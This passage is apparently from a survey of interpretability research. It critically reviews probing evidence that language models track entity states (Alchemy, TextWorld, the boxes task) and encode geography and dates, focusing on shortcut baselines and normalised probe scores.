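Choosing requires some understanding of the instructions. In the example, the instruction that empties the third beaker uses the word "Pour" and refers to the beaker as "the last red beaker" instead of giving its number. A rule that searched for "drain the third beaker" would miss this instruction and still treat the beaker as full. Identifying the last red beaker can also depend on earlier changes.

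The probe was good at distinguishing emptied beakers from unchanged ones. If its accuracy on hard beakers was 3.1% for BART too, it must have got about 81% of the emptied beakers right to reach 55.4% on all changed beakers. It also got 87% of the unchanged ones right. The no-change rule gets all of the unchanged beakers right but none of the emptied ones. Even after a single instruction, that rule must get at least one beaker in seven (14.3%) wrong, while the probe's error rate was 11.3%.

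Information about a beaker's state was also located in the words that describe that beaker. When Li and colleagues read the state from the words that describe a different beaker, accuracy was barely above the 32.4% that comes from always answering "empty". A network with random weights scored about ten points lower than the pretrained ones. Correct answers on hard beakers can account for at most 0.4 points of that gap, so nearly all of the benefit of training was on unchanged and emptied beakers.

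The Alchemy results support a narrower claim than the original one. A linear probe can detect that BART and T5 connect an emptying instruction with the beaker it refers to. The probe's predictions show almost no sign that the networks also keep a record of each beaker's contents and update it as liquid moves.

Jacob Andreas, one of the three authors, has since responded in a talk, *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024). He summarizes the follow-up work's argument as "our alchemy task was too easy", and he accepts that most of the probe's accuracy is achievable by noting only whether each beaker has been emptied. But he adds that none of the purely syntactic rules his group had tried quite matched the probe, which he calls "a little bit of evidence" for something deeper. He gives no scores for those rules. A hand-written rule may also be worse than BART at working out which beaker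 an instruction refers to, in which case the probe would beat the rule even if it captured no more information about the beakers' contents.

Toshniwal also tested the behaviour of the same BART setup. For each of 100 texts, the fine-tuned model chose the most probable of 100 candidate next instructions, only some of which were possible given the beakers' contents. It chose a possible instruction 48% of the time, while random choice would do so about 46% of the time, with a standard deviation of nearly five points. Toshniwal concludes that even if the model had learned the states, it most likely wasn't using them to predict the next instruction.

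He also trained BART to write out the current state alongside its usual task. Its accuracy rose to 92.2% on beakers and 57.8% on whole states, and it chose a possible instruction 70% of the time. The 92.2% is above the trivial share of 87.6%, unlike the original 75%. If that share is the same in his test set, the model must have got at least (0.922 − 0.876) / 0.124, or 37%, of the hard beakers right. So BART can learn to do much better on hard beakers when its training includes the correct states.

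### TextWorld

The probes scored far higher on TextWorld than on Alchemy, correctly predicting up to 96.9% of entities and 53.8% of whole states. Kim and Schuster object that many of the facts are the same in every game (the chest drawer, for instance, is always in the bedroom), so a probe can learn them without using the transcript. They add that the other facts are heavily skewed. A baseline that always gives the most common answer from the training data is 88.5% accurate.

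Li and colleagues had reported 81.8% for their own most-frequent-answer baseline, which may not measure the same thing as Kim and Schuster's 88.5%. Li and colleagues count an answer as correct only if every fact about an object or pair of objects is right. Kim and Schuster don't say what unit their figure counts. If it counts single facts, it would be higher than 81.8% for the same guesses, and comparing it with the probe's 96.9% would understate the probe's advantage, because the probe would also score higher on single facts. Even if both baselines are comparable with the probe's score, the probe makes 73% fewer errors than the 88.5% baseline and 83% fewer than the 81.8% baseline.

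Frequent answers don't explain the whole-state scores either, since always giving the most frequent state gets only 1.8% of whole states right. The probe's lead over the baselines is largest for properties such as open, closed and locked. The probe on BART got every property of every object right in 94.5% of texts, compared with 33.4% for always giving the most frequent state and 9.7% for assuming no change. For relations between objects, such as which container a key is in, it got everything right in 49.6% of texts, compared with 24.8% and 30.1% for the same two baselines.

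Facts that never vary can't be the whole explanation either. The rooms have the same layout in every game, so a probe that had memorised the constant facts should do best on questions about layout, such as whether the kitchen is east of the bedroom. The actual probe had its highest error rate on these questions, 11.8%, compared with under 0.5% for whether something is open, closed, locked or eaten. This may be because the correct label for layout facts still depends on how much of the house the player has explored.

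Cues in the wording, similar to "drain" in Alchemy, are a more plausible shortcut. The sentence "You close the chest" practically states that the chest is closed. Li and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that the same sentence also makes "the chest is open" false without using the word "open", and that only about half of the actions share any words with the facts they change. That rules out simple word matching, but a probe trained on labelled examples can still learn that "close" goes with "not open", just as it can learn that "drain" goes with "empty".

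Andreas thinks something like this is probably happening. He suggests that the network collects for each object what the text has most recently said about it, along with the implications, and that the probe checks whether a given thing has been said. The published scores fit this. Reading T5's vectors only at an object's last mention gave 97.6%, slightly better than the average over all mentions, and reading them only at the first mention gave 95.9%. The latest thing said about a door is usually enough to determine its state. Nobody has separated the TextWorld cases into trivial and non-trivial ones, as Kim and Schuster did for Alchemy, so the objections weaken the TextWorld result without overturning it.

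### Reading one object from the mentions of another

If a network keeps a separate record for each object, the state of a chest should be hard to read from the words "old key". Li and colleagues tested this in TextWorld by pairing objects at random and training the probe to read each object's state from mentions of its partner. They included only objects whose partner also appeared in the text, and reran the main probe on the same objects for comparison.

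| Tokens that the probe reads | BART, entities | T5, entities | BART, states | T5, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the object | 91.3% | 94.6% | 50.2% | 53.8% |
| Mentions of another object | 88.9% | 93.2% | 50.2% | 50.4% |

Reading the wrong object lowered probe scores by between zero and about three points. Li and colleagues reported this, compared the test to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, and concluded that how local the information is depends on the dataset and the model.

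The more likely of two explanations is that the encoder spreads information about the whole scene across many tokens. The other is that the probe hardly uses the activations. It also receives the sentence that states the candidate fact, so it could learn that chests are usually closed and give that answer regardless of the vectors. But then its whole-state score should be close to the 1.8% of the most-frequent-state rule, and it was about 50%. The restricted set of objects makes this comparison inexact, but the difference is very large. Reading the state of a chest from an "old key" in a different game would help decide between the explanations, because it would remove all information specific to the game while leaving the typical answers unchanged.

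If the information is spread out in this way, TextWorld offers little support for the idea that the network has a structured model with a separate entry for each object. Support for that part of the claim comes from Alchemy, where the score dropped sharply when the probe read the wrong beaker.

### Harder tasks

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), which shares authors with the 2021 paper, still cites it in the background section as evidence that language models encode states. The 2025 paper studies a much less forgiving task, in which a network tracks the order of a row of objects through a series of reshuffles. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so if the reshuffles are random, repeating the initial order is right less than 1% of the time. Some networks still found a partial shortcut. They first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even,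 which eliminates half of the possible orders, and then worked out which of the remaining orders was correct.

Kim and Schuster kept to everyday English and replaced the beakers with boxes of objects. Their stories include no arithmetic, colour mixing or instructions that empty a box outright.

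## Entity tracking once the easy cases are removed

Kim and Schuster wanted a test that a model could not pass without following the changes. They set four rules for designing one:

1. The correct answers should not resemble situations that are common in a model's training text. Eggs often end up in a bowl, so a model might give that answer without reading the recipe.
2. No single word or phrase should reveal the answer without the earlier text, as "drain" often does in Alchemy.
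3. Any examples or training stories that the model receives should share few words with the test stories.
4. The model should not be able to answer by putting new names into a story it has already seen.

### The boxes task

Each story has seven boxes, each holding up to three objects from a list of 100 ordinary nouns, such as "book" and "brain". The opening lists each box's contents and is followed by up to twelve random instructions to put objects into a box, remove them, or move them to another box. Any instruction that empties a box names the contents. To enforce the fourth rule, Kim and Schuster reduced each opening to the number of objects in each box, such as 2111111, and allowed no such pattern to appear in both the training and the test stories.

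The table follows an example from Tang and colleagues, who use a slightly reworded version of the task. Boxes 3 to 6 each hold one object, and their contents never change.

| Instruction | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

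The model has to continue a text that ends with "Box 1 contains the". Its answer is correct only if it names the peach, the watch and the apple, in any order, and nothing else.

Copying a box's contents from the opening description would still give the right answer for four of the seven boxes, so Kim and Schuster split their results by the number of operations on a box and by whether its final contents differed from its initial ones. Splitting by the number of operations also separates questions by difficulty, because answering requires combining the opening description with every later operation on that box.

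The two splits can differ. If somebody puts a watch into a box and then takes it out, two operations have affected the box, but copying its contents from the opening description still gives the correct answer.

The basic version still allows one shortcut. Every instruction names the objects it affects, so the last instruction that mentions the apple is enough to locate it. A reader could find the last mention of every object and list the ones that ended up in Box 1, without working out the states in between.

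Two harder versions close this gap. One includes instructions to move the "contents" of a box without naming them. The other includes pairs of objects, such as a big brain and a small brain, and omits the adjective when the box contains only one of them. In both versions, the reader needs to know what is in the box to understand the instruction.

### Which models could do it

Kim and Schuster gave each model two solved examples before the test. GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the initial contents of each box. Flan-T5's accuracy was high for boxes whose contents were the same at the end as at the start, and close to zero for the others.

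Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the random baseline on boxes with new contents. After seven operations, it still named the exact contents more than 25% of the time. It did only slightly worse when the solved examples used different objects and wording from the test. On the two harder versions, its accuracy started above the baseline but fell towards it as operations increased.

Kim and Schuster trained T5, also one of the two models in the Alchemy study, on box stories, and it learned the basic task almost perfectly. On the harder versions, nearly all its errors involved the instructions that depend on a box's current contents. A network that only looked up last mentions would make the same errors, but these instructions may also be harder to learn.

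GPT-3.5's training had included a lot of computer code, and Kim and Schuster suspected that this explained its success. To test the idea, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared openly available base models with versions that had additional training on code. The code versions did better on boxes that at least one operation had affected. The gain was clear for the larger Llama 2 models and for DeepSeek, but small for Gemma and the smallest Llama 2. Additional training on mathematics did not help consistently. The best model, CodeLlama 70B-instruct, got 64.9% of the affected boxes right. But the code versions had also received more training overall, so crediting the code itself would require a comparison with models trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text.

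The 2024 study also shows how untouched boxes can mislead. FLoat is a version of Llama further trained on arithmetic.

| Model | All boxes | No operations | One or more operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 28.7% | 97.9% | 4.3% |
| FLoat 7B | 27.6% | 89.3% | 5.9% |

Llama has the higher overall score, but FLoat did slightly better on the boxes that required any tracking. Neither model beat the random baseline on those boxes. The figures imply that 26% of the boxes were untouched and that these accounted for 89% of Llama's correct answers.

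### Where models stand in 2026

The best current models can follow far longer sequences. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) gave ten models documents in which five people repeatedly swap rooms. Each line names the two people but not their rooms, so the last mention of a person does not reveal where that person is. After 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five rooms right in all five documents. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 got all five rooms right in four documents, and four of the other models did so in none. In one document everyone ended in their starting room, so always answering "nobody moved" would have scored one out of five.

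These models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically used about 28,000 tokens for 1,000 swaps. On a related task with reshuffles of five items, Qwen3.8-27B was right in 96 of 100 cases after two reshuffles when it wrote out intermediate steps. Without intermediate steps, it was right in three of 100 and usually copied the latest reshuffle as its answer. A model that writes down the state as it goes does not need to keep it in its activations, so high scores with written reasoning are weak evidence of an internal record.

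Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, sort such tasks into four levels, using the variables of a computer program as a model:

- A variable gets a value once and keeps it.
- A new value overwrites the old one.
- The new value depends on the old one, as in x = x + 5.
- Variables take their values from each other, as in a swap.

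The basic boxes task resembles the second level, because an object's new location overwrites its old one. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models do well on the first two levels. Their accuracy on the other two falls as the sequences get longer and is close to zero on the hardest problems.

Some of these failures may reflect limits on answer length. When Lee ran 30 long problems from the third level with such a limit, Claude Opus 5.5 solved all 17 it finished and hit the limit on the other 13. GPT-6 Sol hit the limit on only two but solved just one.

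### A running record or an answer on demand?

A model could answer a question about Box 1 by keeping a record of all seven boxes as it reads, or by collecting what the text said about Box 1 only after it reaches the question. Tang and colleagues tried to distinguish these strategies with three sets of linear probes, each with one probe per object. The probes took as input the vector at the final "the", just before the model answers.

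| Probes | What they predict | Correct labels in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Which box the object is in, or "not present" | Box 1 for the apple, peach and watch; Box 2 for the clock; "not present" for the jar |
| Local | Whether the object is in the box in question | "Yes" for the apple, peach and watch |
| Mention | Whether the text mentions the object | "Yes" for nine objects, including the jar |

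The global probes should succeed if the model keeps a full record at this token, but only the local probes should succeed if it collects the answer on demand.

Tang and colleagues focus on non-trivial accuracy, which counts only the mentioned objects, because the labels are heavily skewed towards "not present". On CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 at every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The mention probes were also accurate, so the vector contains information about the rest of the scene, but apparently not sorted by box. The global probes also did poorly on the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

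A chance level of 0.5 is too low a baseline for the local probes, because always answering "no" would score nearly as well as they do. Their recall of 63% is better evidence that they found the contents.

The global probes' small lead over chance doesn't require a partial record of the whole scene. Suppose that each box holds one-seventh of the objects and that the activations reveal only the contents of the box in question. A probe that placed those objects correctly and guessed among the other six boxes for the rest would score

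1/7 + (6/7 × 1/6) = 2/7, or about 29%.

Tang and colleagues also looked for a running record in two other places. The first was the box number inside each instruction, where probes should be able to read that box's contents so far if the network keeps such a record. The probes did poorly. On Llama-3.1-70B, they found 51% of the objects present, and only 15% of the objects they reported were there. The second was the sequence of layers at the final token. If the network worked through the instructions one after another, the contents after the first instruction should be easiest to read in an early layer and the final contents in a later one, but earlier and final contents were readable at around the same layers.

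They conclude that the models gather the relevant information in parallel once the question makes clear which box matters, rather than building up a world state as they read.

The models' mistakes support this conclusion. Tang and colleagues found that an instruction to remove an object leaves a kind of tag on the object's name, which makes the model less likely to name that object for any box. This works in the ordinary task because each object appears in only one box. But suppose the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0. A record organised by box would still list the hat in Box 3. In stories like this, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the object out 84% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time. Erasing the tag at a single layer brought the object back in 66% and 59% of these failures, respectively.

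However, the larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, can't be relying on the tag alone. In stories where an object was removed and later put back, it left the object out in only 1% of cases, compared with 62% for CodeLlama-13B.

CodeLlama-13B also did poorly on the task. In the set-up that the probes used, it gave the full contents of non-empty boxes only 13% of the time after one operation and 29% after two. The missing record might therefore help explain why the model fails, instead of showing how a successful model works. Llama-3.1-70B got 91% right after one operation when the prompt included two solved examples, but its probes used a prompt without examples, and with that prompt it got 29%.

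The negative results also have technical limits. A linear probe at one token could miss a record spread over many tokens or stored nonlinearly. The probes inside the instructions read only the last layer, where the activations may mostly serve to predict the next word. The evidence that these two models collect answers on demand is fairly strong, but it doesn't rule out a running record elsewhere in them or in better models.

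The earlier paper *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) suggested something similar. It had models plan how to rearrange objects among containers. In the models that planned well, probes tended to recover information needed to reach the goal, such as which object to handle next, better than the full arrangement. Similarly, a model needs little information about the other six boxes to answer a question about one.

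### Small models and natural stories

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argue that the boxes task is so artificial that its results understate small models' abilities. They instead test models on stories about somebody tidying a room. In one, Emma puts a wallet into a bag and then moves it to a box. The model is correct if, of two continuations, it gives the higher probability to the one in which Emma later takes the wallet from the box.

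Guessing scores 50% on this test. Accuracy in the Pythia models rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. Human readers, who had 40 seconds per story, scored 79.3%, and Pythia matched them at 410 million parameters. Results stayed within three percentage points when the stories used invented words or absurd objects, such as a skyscraper, so the models weren't relying on associations such as keys being kept in boxes.

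This is good evidence that small models can connect an object with its latest location in ordinary prose. It doesn't contradict Tang and colleagues, because the test measures only the models' outputs, and Drożdż and Heilbron accept that it can't show how the models produce them. In all their published example stories, the last sentence that moves the object also names its final location, so a model could look up that sentence when it needs the location, without keeping a record as the story proceeds.

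In the simplest stories, a model may also be able to choose correctly just by favoring repeated words. The correct continuation of the wallet story has Emma move the wallet from the box to the bag, both already mentioned, while the incorrect one has her move it from the bag to a basket, which is new. The published examples have this imbalance at the two simplest of five levels, which account for 100 of the 550 trials, so it could explain only a small part of the larger models' success.

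The stories also leave the role of code open, because Pythia's training data included some.

### Decoding a whole story

Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tried to recover the location of every object after every sentence. The stories come from bAbI, a collection of simple generated texts in which people walk between rooms and pick things up or drop them. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B, reading one vector at the end of each sentence, got 42.0% of the locations right and not a single whole story. A more elaborate decoder got 98.1% of the locations and 82.8% of the stories right. It works in three steps:

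1. A small network reads the vector at the end of each sentence and scores where each person might be and who might be holding each object.
2. It also scores every possible change since the previous sentence, and the decoder picks the sequence of states with the highest total score.
3. A fixed rule gives a held object the location of its holder and leaves a dropped object where it was.

Easy cases don't explain this result. The decoder located people correctly 99.6% of the time when they had just moved and 98.5% of the time when they had not. A version that used only the sentences so far still got 97.3% of object locations right, so high accuracy didn't require later sentences.

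But Liu then replaced the activations with the input embeddings of the current sentence, the vectors that represent its words before the network processes them. The same decoder scored 98.5%. The decoder could therefore track the story itself from a description of each event, so its success on Qwen's activations is no evidence that Qwen tracks the story.

The scores without the second step are more informative about Qwen. When the decoder had to use each sentence's vector separately, its accuracy fell to 46.2%. It seems much easier to decode what has just happened from the vector at the end of a sentence than to decode the whole situation so far, though Liu's main experiments read only one layer.

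### Networks trained to report the state

Transformers, the networks behind all these language models, can learn to compute a running state. In the 2025 study of reshuffled objects, Li and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 100 reshuffles to give the order of three or five objects after each one. Linear probes could read the current order from the activations. When the researchers copied activations from one input into another, the predictions changed accordingly.

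The networks did not appear to work through the reshuffles one at a time. In the simpler of the two methods they learned, each layer combines neighbouring stretches of the sequence. A vector contains the joint effect of the last two reshuffles after one layer, the last four after two layers, and the last eight after three. Seven layers can cover 128 reshuffles, which is enough for a sequence of 100. Once a stretch reaches back to the beginning, its joint effect gives the current order. The probe results fitted this account, because the share of orders the probes could read grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer.

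These networks had to output the state after every reshuffle, so their activations unsurprisingly contained it. This wouldn't count as an "emergent" world model in the sense defined earlier. Their accuracy also dropped steeply on sequences much longer than those in training.

Tang and colleagues suspect their own results differ because box instructions name the objects. A reshuffle instead moves whatever is in each position, so a network can't find an object by looking up its last mention. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

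## Cues in the input text: places, dates, truth and user attributes

The word "drain" in Alchemy and the last mention of an object in the boxes task are shortcut features, which are surface cues in the input that predict the label without the computation a study is meant to detect. Kim and Schuster could look for such cues by reading the stories. Reading doesn't work for 40,000 place names, where a useful cue may be a spelling pattern that no reader would notice. A researcher can instead train a classifier on the text alone and measure how well it predicts the label.

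### Measuring cues without the network

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical text-only classifier. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number is the word's frequency in the prompt, scaled down for words that occur in most prompts and up for rare ones. A linear classifier then learns one weight per word. This is the same kind of model as a linear probe, with word counts in place of activations, and it is trained and tested on the same examples as the probe.

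The counts can also cover pairs of neighbouring words or short sequences of letters. Letter sequences suit names because most names in a test set never occur in the training set, but parts of them do. "Knoxville" contains "vill", which is common in place names in France and the United States and rare in Asia, so a classifier trained without Knoxville can make a reasonable guess about its longitude.

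How well a classifier does from word counts alone depends heavily on the property. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance, so a high probe score for toxicity would mean little. For sentiment, word counts reached 0.83 and a classifier on activations reached 0.97. Sentiment depends on how words combine ("not bad" is praise), which word counts mostly miss. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text-only classifier and always guessing the most common class.

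### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg uses text-only classifiers to put probe scores on a common scale. Let T be the property that the probe predicts, I everything the network receives, and O a simple description of I, such as a count of letter sequences. The floor is the share of the variation in T that the best possible prediction from O accounts for, and the ceiling is the same share for I:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

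ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Var(T) is the variance of the property over all cases, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains once O is known. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. The normalised score U is the share of the headroom that a probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

U is 0 if the probe only matches the simple description, negative if it does worse, and 1 if it extracts everything the input reveals. For categories, Garg uses accuracy instead of the share of variation.

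Take the probes that predict the coordinates of places around the world from the activations of Llama-2-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They reach an R² of 0.91, while letter sequences alone reach 0.61. With a ceiling of 1,

U = (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77.

So the probes recover about three-quarters of what spelling leaves unexplained.

Raw scores can mislead, as an example from biology shows. Garg trained probes on scGPT, a network for data on gene activity in single cells. The probe scored 0.81 on one set of cells and 0.57 on another. But the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the ceiling was 0.97 for both, so the values of U were much closer, at 0.57 and 0.52.

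The ceiling can change too. Garg also trained small transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies. When the studies became noisier, the data contained less information about one statistic, and the ceiling for that statistic fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but U hardly changed (0.78 and 0.82), so the lower score is not by itself evidence that the network had stopped computing the statistic properly.

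In those experiments Garg could calculate or estimate the ceiling. For an Othello board it is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Nobody can estimate the ceiling for names and statements from the probe's training data, because locating a city, for example, takes knowledge that those data don't contain. Garg therefore sets it to 1, the highest possible value. This choice can only lower a positive U. If the true ceiling for world places were 0.95, U would be 0.88 instead of 0.77.

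Errors in the floor have the opposite effect, because a weak text classifier underestimates the floor and so inflates U. With a floor of 0.70, the same probes would have a U of 0.70. The number of training examples alone can make a difference of this size. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-count classifier for toxicity scored 0.84 with 500 labels and 0.90 with about 5,000. Garg therefore treats U for published language-model probes as approximate.

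The floor Garg measures for these probes also differs from the floor as formally defined. The spelling of "Los Angeles" identifies the city, so a reader with an atlas could turn place names into coordinates almost perfectly, and the formally defined floor would be close to the ceiling. The measured floor is what a classifier can learn about spelling from the probe's own training examples. The headroom above it is what the network adds, whether by remembering facts from its training or by computing something from the input.

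### A map of the world

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map from a language model. They gave Llama-2 models names such as "Los Angeles" or "Cleopatra", recorded the vector at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates. Their six datasets included 39,585 places around the world and 28,389 newspaper headlines. The probes did well on held-out names, and did better with larger models. Multilayer probes did little better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

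Garg counted the sequences of two to four characters in the exact strings the models received, and split the names into the same training and test sets. The table compares the resulting baseline scores with the published probe scores. In each pair, the first number is for the 7-billion-parameter model and the second is for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Names | Spelling floor | Probe R² | U |
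|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

Some cues are easy to find. About a quarter of the world places came with the name of a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rearranged these to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe wouldn't take its vector from the word "Iowa", but the word stayed in the string. Still, at the scale of a country or the world, spelling leaves a lot of the variation in location unexplained, and the probes recover most of that variation, so the networks clearly encode something about where these places are.

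On the New York City collection, by contrast, neither model's probe clearly beats the floor. The larger model's score of 0.36 lies inside the floor's 95% confidence interval (0.29 to 0.37), and the smaller model's published score of 0.219 lies below it. Garg reran the smaller model's probe and got 0.218, so a mismatch in method is unlikely to be the cause. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, and these cues are enough to match the probes' scores. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the largest model had its biggest relative lead on this collection, and suggested that sufficiently large models could form detailed maps of individual cities. The lead could equally be due to larger models being better at using the borough names.

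A probe can score below the floor even though the network received the same string, because the text classifier has access to every letter, while the probe has only one vector, which may not preserve the spelling. A low score also doesn't show that the network lacks a map of New York. The network might have one that a linear probe at the last token misses, or the probe might be using real knowledge of some landmarks and happen to get the same score that borough names alone would give. Conditional probing, which trains one probe on the text features and activations together, can at least show whether the activations add any information to the text features.

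### Countries or coordinates?

Besides spelling, a place's country could let a probe estimate its coordinates even if the network doesn't store a map. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the possibility that the network stores only which country each place is in. The probe could then learn each country's coordinates from its training labels and put every place at the centre of its country.

Barenholtz predicted each held-out place's coordinates by averaging the coordinates of the training places in its true country, and got an R² of about 0.96. That is higher than any of the published scores, so a probe could reach those scores by identifying only the country. The scores alone therefore can't show that the network encodes location any more finely than that.

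Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probe by leaving whole countries out of its training data. For each place, they measured a "proximity error", the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random predictions would give 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was missing from the training data. In the United States, it rose from 0.121 to 0.188 with states held out. In New York, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433 with boroughs held out, which is not much better than random.

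The world result rules out the simplest version of the objection, because the probe has no labels for a country left out of its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark called the result weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction but the wrong place, and they attributed this to the probe memorising how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. They also acknowledged that a hierarchy of regions could produce the result. If a network groups Norway with Sweden and Denmark, a probe would place Norway fairly well even if the network doesn't represent Norway's coordinates.

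Barenholtz tried the same test with whole continents, training each probe on four and having it predict the locations of places on the fifth. For both language models, Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, the predictions were worse than giving the average coordinates of all the places. This is a harsh test, because a probe must extrapolate far beyond most of the longitudes in its training data to place the Americas. The test also scores absolute positions, so it doesn't show whether the probe placed locations on the missing continent correctly relative to one another.

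### Geography from word associations

If texts about places in the same region use similar words, a network could give those places similar vectors without learning where they are. Static word embeddings can help measure this effect because they depend only on which words usually occur near each other. Liétard and colleagues made the comparison with static embeddings two years before the Llama-2 study.

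Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to locate 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They compared Word2Vec, a set of static embeddings, with five language models of that period, measuring how much each reduced the error relative to a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With multilayer probes, Word2Vec reduced the error by 67% and the best language model, the larger BERT, by 59%. With linear probes, the larger BERT did better than Word2Vec, at 56% to 50%. Average errors were large for all the models, at roughly 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres.

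Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this poor result to model size, since the largest of those models had 345 million parameters. Barenholtz's reanalysis partly supports them. On Gurnee and Tegmark's world places, averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50–0.59, well below Llama-2's. But averaging the words in a name loses information about which place the name refers to, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. Each article's vector summarises both the words that appear around links to it and the articles it shares links with. The next table covers the places that have such a vector. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average, which measures how well a probe orders places within a country. Paired numbers are for latitude and longitude.

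| Source of the vectors | R² | Median error | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Barenholtz describes the article vectors as matching Pythia, which is true of R² and of the correlation within countries, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² depends mostly on the largest errors, so two probes can have the same R² even if one is much more accurate on a typical place. The article vectors also have an advantage because Barenholtz supplies the correct article for each place, while a language model has to identify the place from its name.

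The clues in word associations are often indirect. Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors are most similar to those of eastern or western place names. Eastern names were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western names were closer to the names of American universities such as "purdue". None of these words specifies a location, but a linear probe can add up thousands of such associations.

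Llama-2's advantage over word vectors lies mostly in getting the country right, and Barenholtz argues that richer word associations could produce this too. But in one experiment, he removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear rule could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the rest. Within countries, the new probe's predictions correlated with true positions at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, up from 0.35 and 0.23 for the ordinary probe. This suggests that Llama-2-7B contains a fair amount of information about where places lie within their countries, most of which an ordinary probe misses because differences between countries dominate its training.

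A model may learn both word associations and a map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places. It proves that word-embedding models trained on such text arrange places on a curved sheet that resembles a map, and finds the same shapes in larger language models. If that is right, a network can acquire a rough map from the statistics of text. The comparison with word embeddings then shows that forming the map takes no elaborate computation, but it doesn't show that the network lacks one.

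### Dates

Names give clues to dates as well as places. The letter sequences in a historical figure's name predict the year of death with an R² of 0.60, and probes on the larger Llama-2 model close 58% of the gap between that score and a perfect 1. For headlines, the larger model's probes close a similar share of the gap, but the smaller model's probes close only 21%.

The result is strongest for songs, films and books, where the spelling baseline scores only 0.16 and the probes recover 75–86% of the headroom. The baseline score may be low partly because Gurnee and Tegmark put all of a creator's works in either the training set or the test set, so a classifier couldn't learn when a creator was active from one title and apply it to another. But each string included the creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It". If the network encoded only when King was writing, a probe could still date the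 book fairly well, so the probes' score doesn't establish that the network encodes the release dates of individual works.

Holding out periods reduced probe performance much less than holding out countries. When Gurnee and Tegmark removed a whole century of historical figures from the training data, the average proximity error for the larger model rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. A missing century is easier to place than a missing country because centuries lie along a single line, usually with neighbours on both sides. Barenholtz made the test harder by holding out five much longer periods in turn. R² fell to 0.19 for Llama-2-7B but was below zero for averaged word vectors, so the language model has something that the word vectors lack.

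The timeline is coarse. Nearly all of the variation in the year of death lies between centuries, so a predictor given only each person's century would have an R² of almost exactly 1. Within centuries, the correlation between predicted and true years was at most 0.12 for every model and word embedding that Barenholtz tested. Llama-2-7B's R² of 0.78 on all held-out figures corresponds to a median error of 95 years.

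### True and false statements

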